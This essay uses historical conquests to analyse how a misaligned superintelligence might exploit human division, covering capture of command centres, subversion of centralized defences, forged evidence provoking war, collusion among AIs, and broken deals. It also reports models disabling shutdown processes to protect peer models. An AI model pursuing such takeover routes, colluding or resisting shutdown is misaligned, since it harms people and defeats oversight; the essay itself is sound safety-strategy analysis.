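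Townsend also argues that Spanish strength helped create the division. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards at first and made peace after Cortés burned more than ten of their villages. Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, offered a year's tax relief to towns that refused to change sides, but the Spaniards could burn a town the next day. Many allies left after the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards during the siege. By Cortés's account, they came back just after another ship arrived with powder and crossbows.

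A group that thinks the invader will win has a good reason to join it early, and each group that joins makes the invader more likely to win. This makes it hard to separate the effect of division from the effect of the invader's strength. If people behaved the same way towards an AI, they would become less united as the AI came to look stronger.

Division also weakened the Aztecs before anyone changed sides. Townsend thinks Moctezuma let the Spaniards into his capital because fighting them outside it was too risky. He might have overwhelmed them by sheer numbers, but his losses would have been enormous, and his subject peoples put up with Aztec rule partly because it kept the peace. Even if he had won, losses that heavy might have made the empire look vulnerable and started a revolt.

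Restall explains the Spanish conquests mostly by epidemics, native disunity and metal weapons working together. A united Mexico would still have caught smallpox. Kokotajlo answers, in the comments on his own post, that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after they had driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, and that it killed his native allies as well. He accepts that the chaos it caused may have helped the Spanish. Disease may have mattered more in Peru, where the previous emperor probably died in an epidemic, leaving his sons to fight over the throne. If so, disease helped cause the division that Pizarro exploited.

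### Better rifles or divided enemies?

Political scientists have looked for a more general pattern beyond Mexico. In a book discussed in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), Paul MacDonald examined British conquests in India, southern Africa and Nigeria. He found that conquest was easiest when local leaders had close ties to the British and weak ties to one another. The close ties helped the British find reliable collaborators, and the weak ties made it harder for local leaders to organise resistance.

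Peter Liberman, one of the reviewers, thinks the evidence is stronger for division than for ties to the British. The British conquered the divided peoples of the Niger Delta despite having few earlier ties there. But he doubts that division explains the timing. Nearly half of all such conquests since 1815 happened in the 1880s and 1890s, after Western armies got modern rifles, and societies all over the world are unlikely to have become more divided at the same moment. Division might still explain which of them fell most easily once Western armies had those rifles.

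Another reviewer, Michael Neiberg, offers the American Revolution as a counterexample. Britain lost even though many colonists were loyal to it and it had friends in Canada and among the western Indian nations. MacDonald replies that loyalists gave the British much less help than expected in the 1777 campaign that ended in defeat at Saratoga. Neiberg also thinks Britain won its Opium Wars against China largely through better technology and organisation. But China is a poor example of a united defender because rebellions had weakened its government.

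Ethiopia is a better test, because foreign armies invaded it three times in less than seventy years. In 1868 Britain sent 13,000 soldiers to free hostages held by Emperor Tewodros II. Much of the country was already in revolt against him, and three powerful princes promised to cooperate with the British. Tewodros had only about 4,000 troops left. In the main battle the British killed at least 700 of them and lost two men. They then stormed his fortress, where he killed himself. The British went home with the hostages.

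One of the three princes was Menelik, who later became emperor. According to HistoryNet, he had seen what disunity did to the empire and concluded that it needed both unity and modern weapons. Meanwhile, Italy was taking land along the coast. The historian Raymond Jonas writes in *Battle of Adwa (Adowa), 1896* (2008) that the Italians skilfully exploited rivalries among Ethiopian leaders, and by 1890 they had enough territory to announce the colony of Eritrea.

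Menelik made his own deal with Italy in 1889, recognising its claim to Eritrea in return for arms and a loan, as Greenspan (2022) explains in *How Ethiopia Beat Back Colonizers in the Battle of Adwa*. When the Italians pushed further inland, he united the provincial rulers and raised 80,000 to 120,000 troops from almost every region. They destroyed an Italian army of about 15,000 near the town of Adwa on 1 March 1896.

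Ethiopia was better armed as well as more united than in 1868. History of War's *Battle of Adwa, 1-2 March 1896* puts the Ethiopian stock at more than 70,000 modern rifles and 5 million rounds, so Menelik had over four rifles for every Italian soldier. Liberman thinks these weapons explain why Ethiopia won when others lost. The Italians also blundered when one brigade marched past its position in the dark and almost into the Ethiopian camp. But the rifles would have helped much less if the provinces had been fighting one another, or had sided with the invader as Menelik himself did in 1868.

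Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935, this time with warplanes and chemical weapons, and occupied it. Ethiopians were again mostly united, although at least one important noble went over to the Italians. Ethiopia regained its independence in 1941, after Italy had gone to war with Britain and British forces had joined the Ethiopians. People who lost to a superintelligence would have no outside power to rescue them.

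The Zulu kingdom in southern Africa was united and still lost. When Britain invaded in January 1879, a Zulu army killed about 1,300 British soldiers and their African allies in one day at Isandlwana. Britain sent reinforcements and won the war by July. As with the Spanish ships, beating the first army wasn't enough, because the invader could lose it and keep fighting.

### Does it help the invader to seize the ruler?

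Pizarro's victory depended on capturing the Inca emperor, Atahualpa. Kokotajlo suggests that the Inca troops nearby held back partly because they feared for his life. Because everyone in the empire expected orders from him, whoever held him could delay resistance for months.

But Pizarro still didn't control the whole empire. Manco Inca rebelled, and his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. According to Dyck, a recent history by R. Alan Covey describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Resistance continued until 1572, forty years after Atahualpa's capture.

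The capture of Moctezuma achieved even less. Cortés claimed to have arrested him soon after reaching Tenochtitlan in November 1519 and to have ruled through him for months. Townsend finds this hard to believe, partly because Cortés wrote that human sacrifices stopped while he was in the city, but one of his own soldiers wrote that they continued every day. Townsend thinks the arrest probably came in about April 1520, when Cortés heard that a rival Spanish force had landed.

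Moctezuma was certainly a prisoner by the time his people rose against the Spaniards. He told them from a rooftop that they couldn't win, but they ignored him, drove the Spaniards out, and chose a new emperor. When that emperor died of smallpox, they chose another, who held the city until August 1521. So seizing a ruler is most useful when people keep obeying him or can't agree on a replacement.

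Some societies without a single ruler held out much longer. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no king for the Spanish to capture. They chose war leaders when they needed them, and after a major victory in 1598 they kept most of their land until Chile's army took it in the 1880s. They also lived far from the centre of Spanish power and had less gold to steal, so their lack of a ruler may not be the main reason they held out.

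Having no central authority doesn't always help a society resist conquest. In the discussion by McAllister and colleagues, Adria Lawrence suggests that many small, weak groups might be easy to conquer, while several strong ones could each require a long and costly campaign. MacDonald suspects that division helps the conqueror in either case, and Lawrence accepts that his British cases support this view. The Mapuche are also a doubtful example of division, since they often fought together without a permanent ruler. Their cooperation was close to human unity, which doesn't require a world government either.

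### How much like a conquistador would an AI be?

The conquests are good evidence that division can turn a modest advantage into a decisive one. The Spaniards in 1519 were strong enough to beat Mexico with half of it on their side, but probably not without that help. The history provides less evidence about opponents with an overwhelming advantage, though Ethiopia's defeat in 1935 and 1936 suggests that unity may make little difference in that case.

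Kokotajlo would accept much of this, because he is arguing about modest advantages. He thinks an AI might need only better software for drones, hacking and persuasion, and about the same edge in cunning that Cortés had. If there are many AIs of roughly similar ability, one slightly better than the rest might be enough.

Cortés needed allies because he had only a few hundred men. An AI could copy itself, so it might never lack strategists, spies or interpreters. Early on, it would still need people for physical work, as the Spaniards needed porters, and human factions could supply those workers. The comparison with Cortés therefore seems reasonable until the AI becomes self-sufficient.

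The conquerors were human, so their enemies could understand and copy their methods. The Aztecs turned captured lances against the Spaniards, and Menelik bought the kinds of weapons Europeans used. But copying took time. Menelik had almost thirty years between the British invasion and Adwa, while the Aztecs had about two years between Cortés's landing and the fall of their capital. People might have even less time against a superintelligence, and might not understand its methods at all. They might be able to copy the AI itself, which is easier than copying a rifle factory, but they would then have to control the copy.

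Reinforcements could favour either side in a conflict between people and an AI. Spain could lose an expedition and send another. An AI that existed in only one data centre could not send reinforcements, so people might need to beat it only once. If it had hidden copies elsewhere, defeating it in one place would be more like the Zulu victory at Isandlwana, after which Britain sent more troops and won the war.

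A government considering an AI's offer could also misjudge what the AI wants, as Tlaxcala misjudged Spain. Carballo explains that a victorious state in the region normally demanded tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans expected something similar from Spain, which wanted direct control. In return for their help, they kept partial self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century. But Spain needed living subjects to work, pay taxes and fight its later wars, and a misaligned AI might not need them.

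## Could unity make people easier to defeat?

Pizarro delayed Inca resistance for months by capturing the emperor, because everyone in the empire expected orders from him. A united humanity might have the same weakness if it depended on a single command, AI project or defence system. An AI that captured it wouldn't have to defeat everyone else separately.

Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of capturing any one command centre, by hacking it, persuading its officers or corrupting their software. If everyone depends on one centre, the AI has a 20 percent chance of winning. If people have five independent centres and can manage with any three, the AI must capture at least three to win, and its chance falls to about 6 percent.

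Splitting up doesn't always help, though. An AI with a 60 percent chance of capturing each centre would have a 68 percent chance of capturing at least three of the five, so people would be slightly better off with a single centre. If people needed to keep all five, even the AI with a 20 percent chance against each would succeed 67 percent of the time. And if all five ran the same software, the AI might capture them all at once.

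### Could an AI turn people's defences against them?

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, discusses an essay in which Buterin warns that a powerful AI could easily subvert top-down defences and use them to attack. He is answering people who think some technologies will be so dangerous that only a dominant power watching everyone could keep the world safe.

A surveillance network that can find every secret laboratory can also find everyone who might resist an AI. An office that can switch off any data centre in the world can also switch off the ones running defensive programs. Even a central record of who has air filters could be dangerous. A commenter called Viliam imagines an AI that releases a virus to kill everyone without a filter and sends someone to shoot the rest.

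Buterin would therefore rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo also prefers armour where possible, but he points out that we deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar. The world might survive some misaligned AIs if they were fairly weak, but someone has to make sure the most powerful ones are trustworthy.

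Kokotajlo doesn't want a dominant power to do this. He agrees with Buterin that building one supreme AI and hoping it is aligned is not the only way forward. He would like governments to regulate AI development together, which he says would create a dominant power only in the sense that the United Nations Security Council is one. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, doubts that a treaty to do this could have "teeth", because China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto the council's decisions.

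The veto makes it hard for an AI to take control of the UN Security Council but easy for it to block the council's decisions. Suppose an AI had a 30 percent chance of winning over each of the five permanent members. It would need all five to use the council's powers for itself, and its chance of winning them all over would be about 0.2 percent. It would need only one to block a decision, and its chance of winning over at least one would be 83 percent.

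Governments could reverse the rule in an emergency, so that any one of the five could shut down a suspicious AI project. An AI would then have to win over all five to keep itself running, but it would need only one to shut down a project that was defending people. A compromise might let any member order a pause of a few days but require a majority to extend it.

Buterin's warning is most convincing about machinery that an AI could operate by itself, such as sensors, drones and remote switches. It is less convincing about a treaty enforced by thousands of inspectors from different countries, since an AI would have to corrupt many of them. Buterin worries that armed forces and their suppliers will demand exemptions from the hardware treaty he favours, and thinks governments must refuse. An exemption would leave the most advanced AI in the hands of people who already have weapons, and few outsiders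 could see what they were doing.

### One AI project or several?

Some people want Western countries to merge their leading AI projects into one, so that companies stop racing each other. Davidson argued against this in his exchange with Kokotajlo, and he also co-wrote Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper concludes that a merger would probably be bad, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way. Its main objection is that a few people could misuse so much power, perhaps to stage a coup. It argues that a merger might either raise or lower the risk of an AI takeover.

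Several of the arguments about coups also apply to a misaligned AI. Competing companies have the expertise to find faults in one another's systems and a reason to publicise them. A merged project would have no such competitors in the West. It would also work more closely with the US government, so the officials meant to check the AI might come to rely on it. Its founders could set up formal checks and balances, but later managers could remove these more easily than a company could remove its competitors.

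There is also a reasonable case for merging. If Western companies pooled their computers, they might get further ahead of China and have time to pause before building superintelligence. A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more money to protect them with. But Forethought points out that China might respond by merging its own projects, speeding up, and trying harder to steal the American model.

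Whether AI companies should merge depends a lot on whether one trustworthy AI is enough to protect people or one misaligned AI is enough to defeat them. Suppose that four separate companies each have an independent 30 percent chance of making a trustworthy superintelligence, and that a merged project would be more careful and have a 50 percent chance. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 76 percent, so keeping them separate is safer if people need only one trustworthy AI. But the chance that all four succeed is less than 1 percent, so merging is safer if a single failure is fatal.

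Davidson leans towards the first view, partly because he thinks a takeover would require years of construction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) leans towards the second. It argues that friendly superintelligences might not be able to protect people from a rogue one, which could choose an attack that is hard to defend against. For example, the rogue superintelligence might secretly prepare and release a lethal virus, then release more viruses while people were still responding to the first. The 76 percent figure is also too high if the companies use similar methods and so tend to make the same mistakes.

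People might end up with a single AI project even if nobody chose to merge the existing ones. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build human-level AI could gradually become a world government in practice. That would be a reason to decide early who controls it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* drafts a treaty for a project that several countries would run together. Such a project would make it harder for one government to seize power, but it would do less to protect people from a misaligned AI, because all the governments would be relying on the same system.

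### Would several superintelligences restrain one another?

Karnofsky and Finnveden both doubt that people would be safer with several superintelligences keeping each other in check than with a single one, because misaligned AIs might join forces against people. Cold Takes compares such AIs to rebels who avoid isolated, doomed attacks and behave until they see a chance to band together and win.

To plot together, the AIs would have to communicate without people stopping them. Each would also have to trust the others enough to take part, and expect to gain more by joining the plot than by exposing it.

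Communication looks like the easiest of these. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found a way to exchange messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems can learn to collude because it is profitable, even if their developers never intended it. Current models also sometimes protect each other without being told to. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested misbehaved to protect another model, sometimes by disabling shutdown processes.

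Trust is harder, except between copies of the same AI, which would probably share goals. Ruthenis discusses AIs with different goals in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. One idea is that very good reasoners all think alike, so each AI could work out what the others would do and cooperate without communicating. Another is that the AIs could jointly build a successor with a weighted mixture of their goals, then hand everything over to it. Each might try to rig the successor in its own favour, but Ruthenis expects them to manage this at least as well as countries manage treaties.

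Ruthenis thinks both ideas are plausible but unnecessary, and tells a simpler story. Two rival industrial nations arrive in the territory of a small tribe. The tribe's negotiator sees that the nations hate each other and secretly offers to help one of them cheat the other. The offer is good enough that the nation seriously considers it. But the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. The first nation hints at the tribe's offer to win small concessions, and the second guesses what is going on and makes a better offer. The nations then agree to cheat the tribe.

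The nations in this story win, even if they don't like each other, because they can exchange many proposals in the time the tribe takes to make one. Superintelligences might have a much larger advantage of this kind, since they could negotiate for what would seem to them like years between two meetings with people.

The tribe is only a story, and weak countries have sometimes done better. In the nineteenth century, Siam stayed independent between British and French colonies, though it had to give up a lot of territory. But Siam's diplomats could understand what the British and French wanted, and people might not understand a superintelligence nearly as well.

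One reader of the post expects instead that AIs that cared at least partly about people would have a natural cause to unite around, as the Allies did against Germany and Japan, while the misaligned AIs would have nothing in common. This seems right if some of the AIs are partly trustworthy, but Ruthenis is discussing what happens if none of them are.

### Could people outbid the other AIs?

A misaligned AI might still help people if they offered it enough. In the comments on Buterin's essay, Gideon Futerman suggests that people could offer one AI 80 percent of all future resources to defeat the others. If there were three AIs, it could expect only about a third by siding with the other AIs.

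Suppose the three AIs have a 90 percent chance of succeeding together. Each would then get 30 percent of future resources, on average, by joining the other two. An AI that cares only about its average share should side with people if it thinks there is more than about a 38 percent chance that they will win and give it what they promised.

But the other AIs can make a counter-offer, as the second nation did. If they offered this AI half of everything, joining them would be worth 45 percent, and people's offer would be better only if their chance were above 56 percent. That would leave the other two AIs with a quarter each, which they might still prefer to a war. People's offer would then have helped the AI get a better deal from them.

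Deals also require trust on both sides. Ruthenis expects a superintelligence to break any deal that people can't enforce, and to sabotage any enforcement tools it gave them.

Davidson argues that people have an advantage over misaligned AIs in earning an AI's trust, since they can make promises through courts and other institutions that they intend to keep. A misaligned AI is planning to lie and break the law, which gives other AIs a reason to doubt its promises. Davidson compares this to revolutions in which the victors turn on each other. Finnveden replies that the AIs wouldn't have to rely on promises if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

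This is a good argument that AIs might accept human offers, but it doesn't address Ruthenis's doubt that they would keep their side of the deal. How much that doubt matters may depend on what an AI agrees to do. If it agrees to reveal where the others have hidden copies of themselves, people can check the information before giving anything in return, so they don't have to trust the AI very much. If it agrees to defeat the others in a war, it will command a victorious army when the time comes to complete the deal. People would therefore be much safer asking an AI for information than asking it to fight for them, though the information would be useful only if they could understand the evidence.

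An informer might also settle for little. Davidson points out that some AIs may get little benefit from extra resources once they have enough. An AI that could do nearly everything it wanted with 1 percent of the world's resources should prefer a 90 percent chance of getting that much to a 50 percent chance of getting a third of everything. But Finnveden worries about resource-hungry AIs, and puts the chance that people would offer them a large share of the future at less than half, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

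### What happens if human groups bid separately?

Davidson notes that a deal doesn't need everyone's approval, because a few people could pay an AI that wanted little. Finnveden accepts that a large bitcoin wallet might satisfy such an AI, but doubts that a few individuals could give an AI lasting legal rights or the means to defend itself. An AI that wanted those would probably need a government's help.

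Several governments might then compete for the same AI. Suppose it would help a united humanity in return for 10 percent of future resources. If three blocs each wanted it as an ally against the other two, they would have to outbid one another. Each might rather give up half of what it had than lose everything, so the AI could be offered much more than 10 percent.

The blocs might also offer things more dangerous than resources, such as weapons, secret data centres or less monitoring. These would make the AI stronger whichever bloc it chose. It could even accept help from all three and then break every promise it had made to them.

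Competition would also make people's promises less believable. If three blocs each offered the AI 40 percent of the world's future resources, together they would have promised 120 percent. No bloc could guarantee what the others would do, so an AI that wanted to be sure of getting its share might prefer to deal with other AIs.

People would get the best terms if they agreed on a single offer and several AIs competed for it. But if a single group of negotiators handled everything, an AI would only have to deceive that group. Governments could agree on one offer and still each have their own experts check the AI's claims.

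### Would a rival stop an AI that its makers trusted?

Human rivalry might also protect people because countries watch their rivals' AI projects more suspiciously than their own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age.

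*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes increasingly severe attacks that a country might make. It might begin by hacking an AI project or secretly corrupting its model, and in extreme cases might destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Ideally, the threat alone would persuade everyone to avoid dangerous projects.

A rival has a reason to act even when the AI's makers see no problem. Suppose American officials think there is only a 5 percent chance that their new superintelligence is misaligned. They might decide to take the risk. Chinese officials would fear the AI whether or not it was misaligned, since an AI that obeyed the Americans could also be used against China. If the AI convinced its makers that it was loyal to them, China would have another reason to stop it.

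If the two countries were close partners, the Chinese officials might have shares in the project, friends on its staff and a promise of access to the AI, which would make them more likely to accept the Americans' assurances. Rivals have less information than partners, but they also have less reason for wishful thinking.

The Chinese officials would be just as willing to sabotage a trustworthy AI. Sabotage can therefore gain time, but it helps people end up with a better AI only if they use that time well.

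### Is the threat of sabotage credible?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr gives several reasons to doubt that the threat would work. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Their spies probably couldn't follow the other side's progress well enough to justify starting a war. And a country that thought it could reach superintelligence before anyone attacked might race ahead, expecting the AI to protect it afterwards.

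There is also no obvious moment to attack. A nuclear strike is a clear red line, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, but an AI project might become dangerous through many small improvements. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal doesn't yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clear red line and a believable threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's project endangered their survival, so governments need to make the situation more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly notes that each side would need to be able to see what the other was doing and sabotage it, and that governments could improve both abilities.

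Mazarr's objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against a plan to hold back a whole country's AI industry. Ruining one training run might take only one good hack, and could delay a misaligned AI by several months. So sabotage might occasionally save people even if the threat of it deterred nobody.

Hacking may not remain an option, however. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence because it would slow both sides down. But it warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible. Countries would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable.

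### How could sabotage help the AI?

An attack on an AI project could start a war between the people who most need to cooperate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a country facing a rival's superintelligence project might gamble on a limited attack with hackers or conventional weapons, hoping the war would stay small. Having options short of nuclear weapons might make the country more willing to strike.

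The attack could be a response to a danger that didn't exist. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A misaligned AI might therefore forge evidence that another country was about to complete a superintelligence. It could also sabotage a data centre and let a rival take the blame, since the sabotage would be as hard to attribute as it was for RAND's players.

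The war could then help the AI even if it destroyed some of the AI's computers. Each government would be under pressure to let AI systems plan its operations, because humans would be too slow. Governments would stop sharing warnings and would be less willing to switch off a suspicious system that was helping them fight. If the attack delayed the AI by six months but kept the United States and China from cooperating for three years, the two countries would be unable to use the extra time to work together.

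Mazarr would replace threats of sabotage with promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. Part of that resilience is protection against power cuts, hacking and other disasters, which would also help against a misaligned AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of trying to limit AI progress.

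But resilience could also help a misaligned AI. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities so that no enemy could destroy them. If a misaligned AI later gained control of those facilities, the government that had protected them would have the same trouble destroying them. A government that followed this advice would need a way to switch off its hidden data centres without the AI's cooperation.

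Rivals could also use their distrust without attacking each other. Katzke and Futerman think each country would prefer that nobody build superintelligence and would race only if it expected the others to, so they want countries to verify that their rivals are holding back. Inspectors from a rival country would still have good reason to look for trouble, but their country could respond to it with a report instead of a bombing.

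Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI, which would make this inspection practical. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are less optimistic about controlling military AI because it is often identical to civilian AI. They suggest that leading countries and companies form a sort of cartel that requires military systems to use distinctive hardware or marks that others can check. Members could still compete, and companies would have a reason to join because they might otherwise lose access to valuable markets.

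### Which kinds of unity are safe?

Sharing warnings makes people stronger without giving an AI much to capture, as long as each country keeps its own sensors and experts. If an AI faked an alarm in one country, the others could check it. The danger increases if every country gets its information from one system, because an AI that controlled it could hide a real attack from everyone or send so many false alarms that people stopped listening.

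Common rules are also fairly safe if many separate authorities enforce them. Countries could agree on one limit for training runs and let their rivals inspect them. An AI that corrupted one team of inspectors would still have to fool the others. A single world inspectorate might be cheaper and more consistent, but an AI would gain much more by corrupting it.

Governments can refuse separate deals without a central authority. Each government only has to turn down the AI's private offers and tell the others about them. One government might still give in, but the AI would then have one ally instead of control over everybody.

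A single command, AI project or defence system could make people easier to defeat, because whoever controls it can give orders that everyone else follows. People might sometimes accept this danger because a single command can act faster than a committee. They could reduce it by agreeing on a plan beforehand and having each country carry out its own part. If 20 countries each controlled the switches for their own data centres, an AI that captured one government could keep that country's machines running, but it couldn't order the other 19 to leave theirs on.
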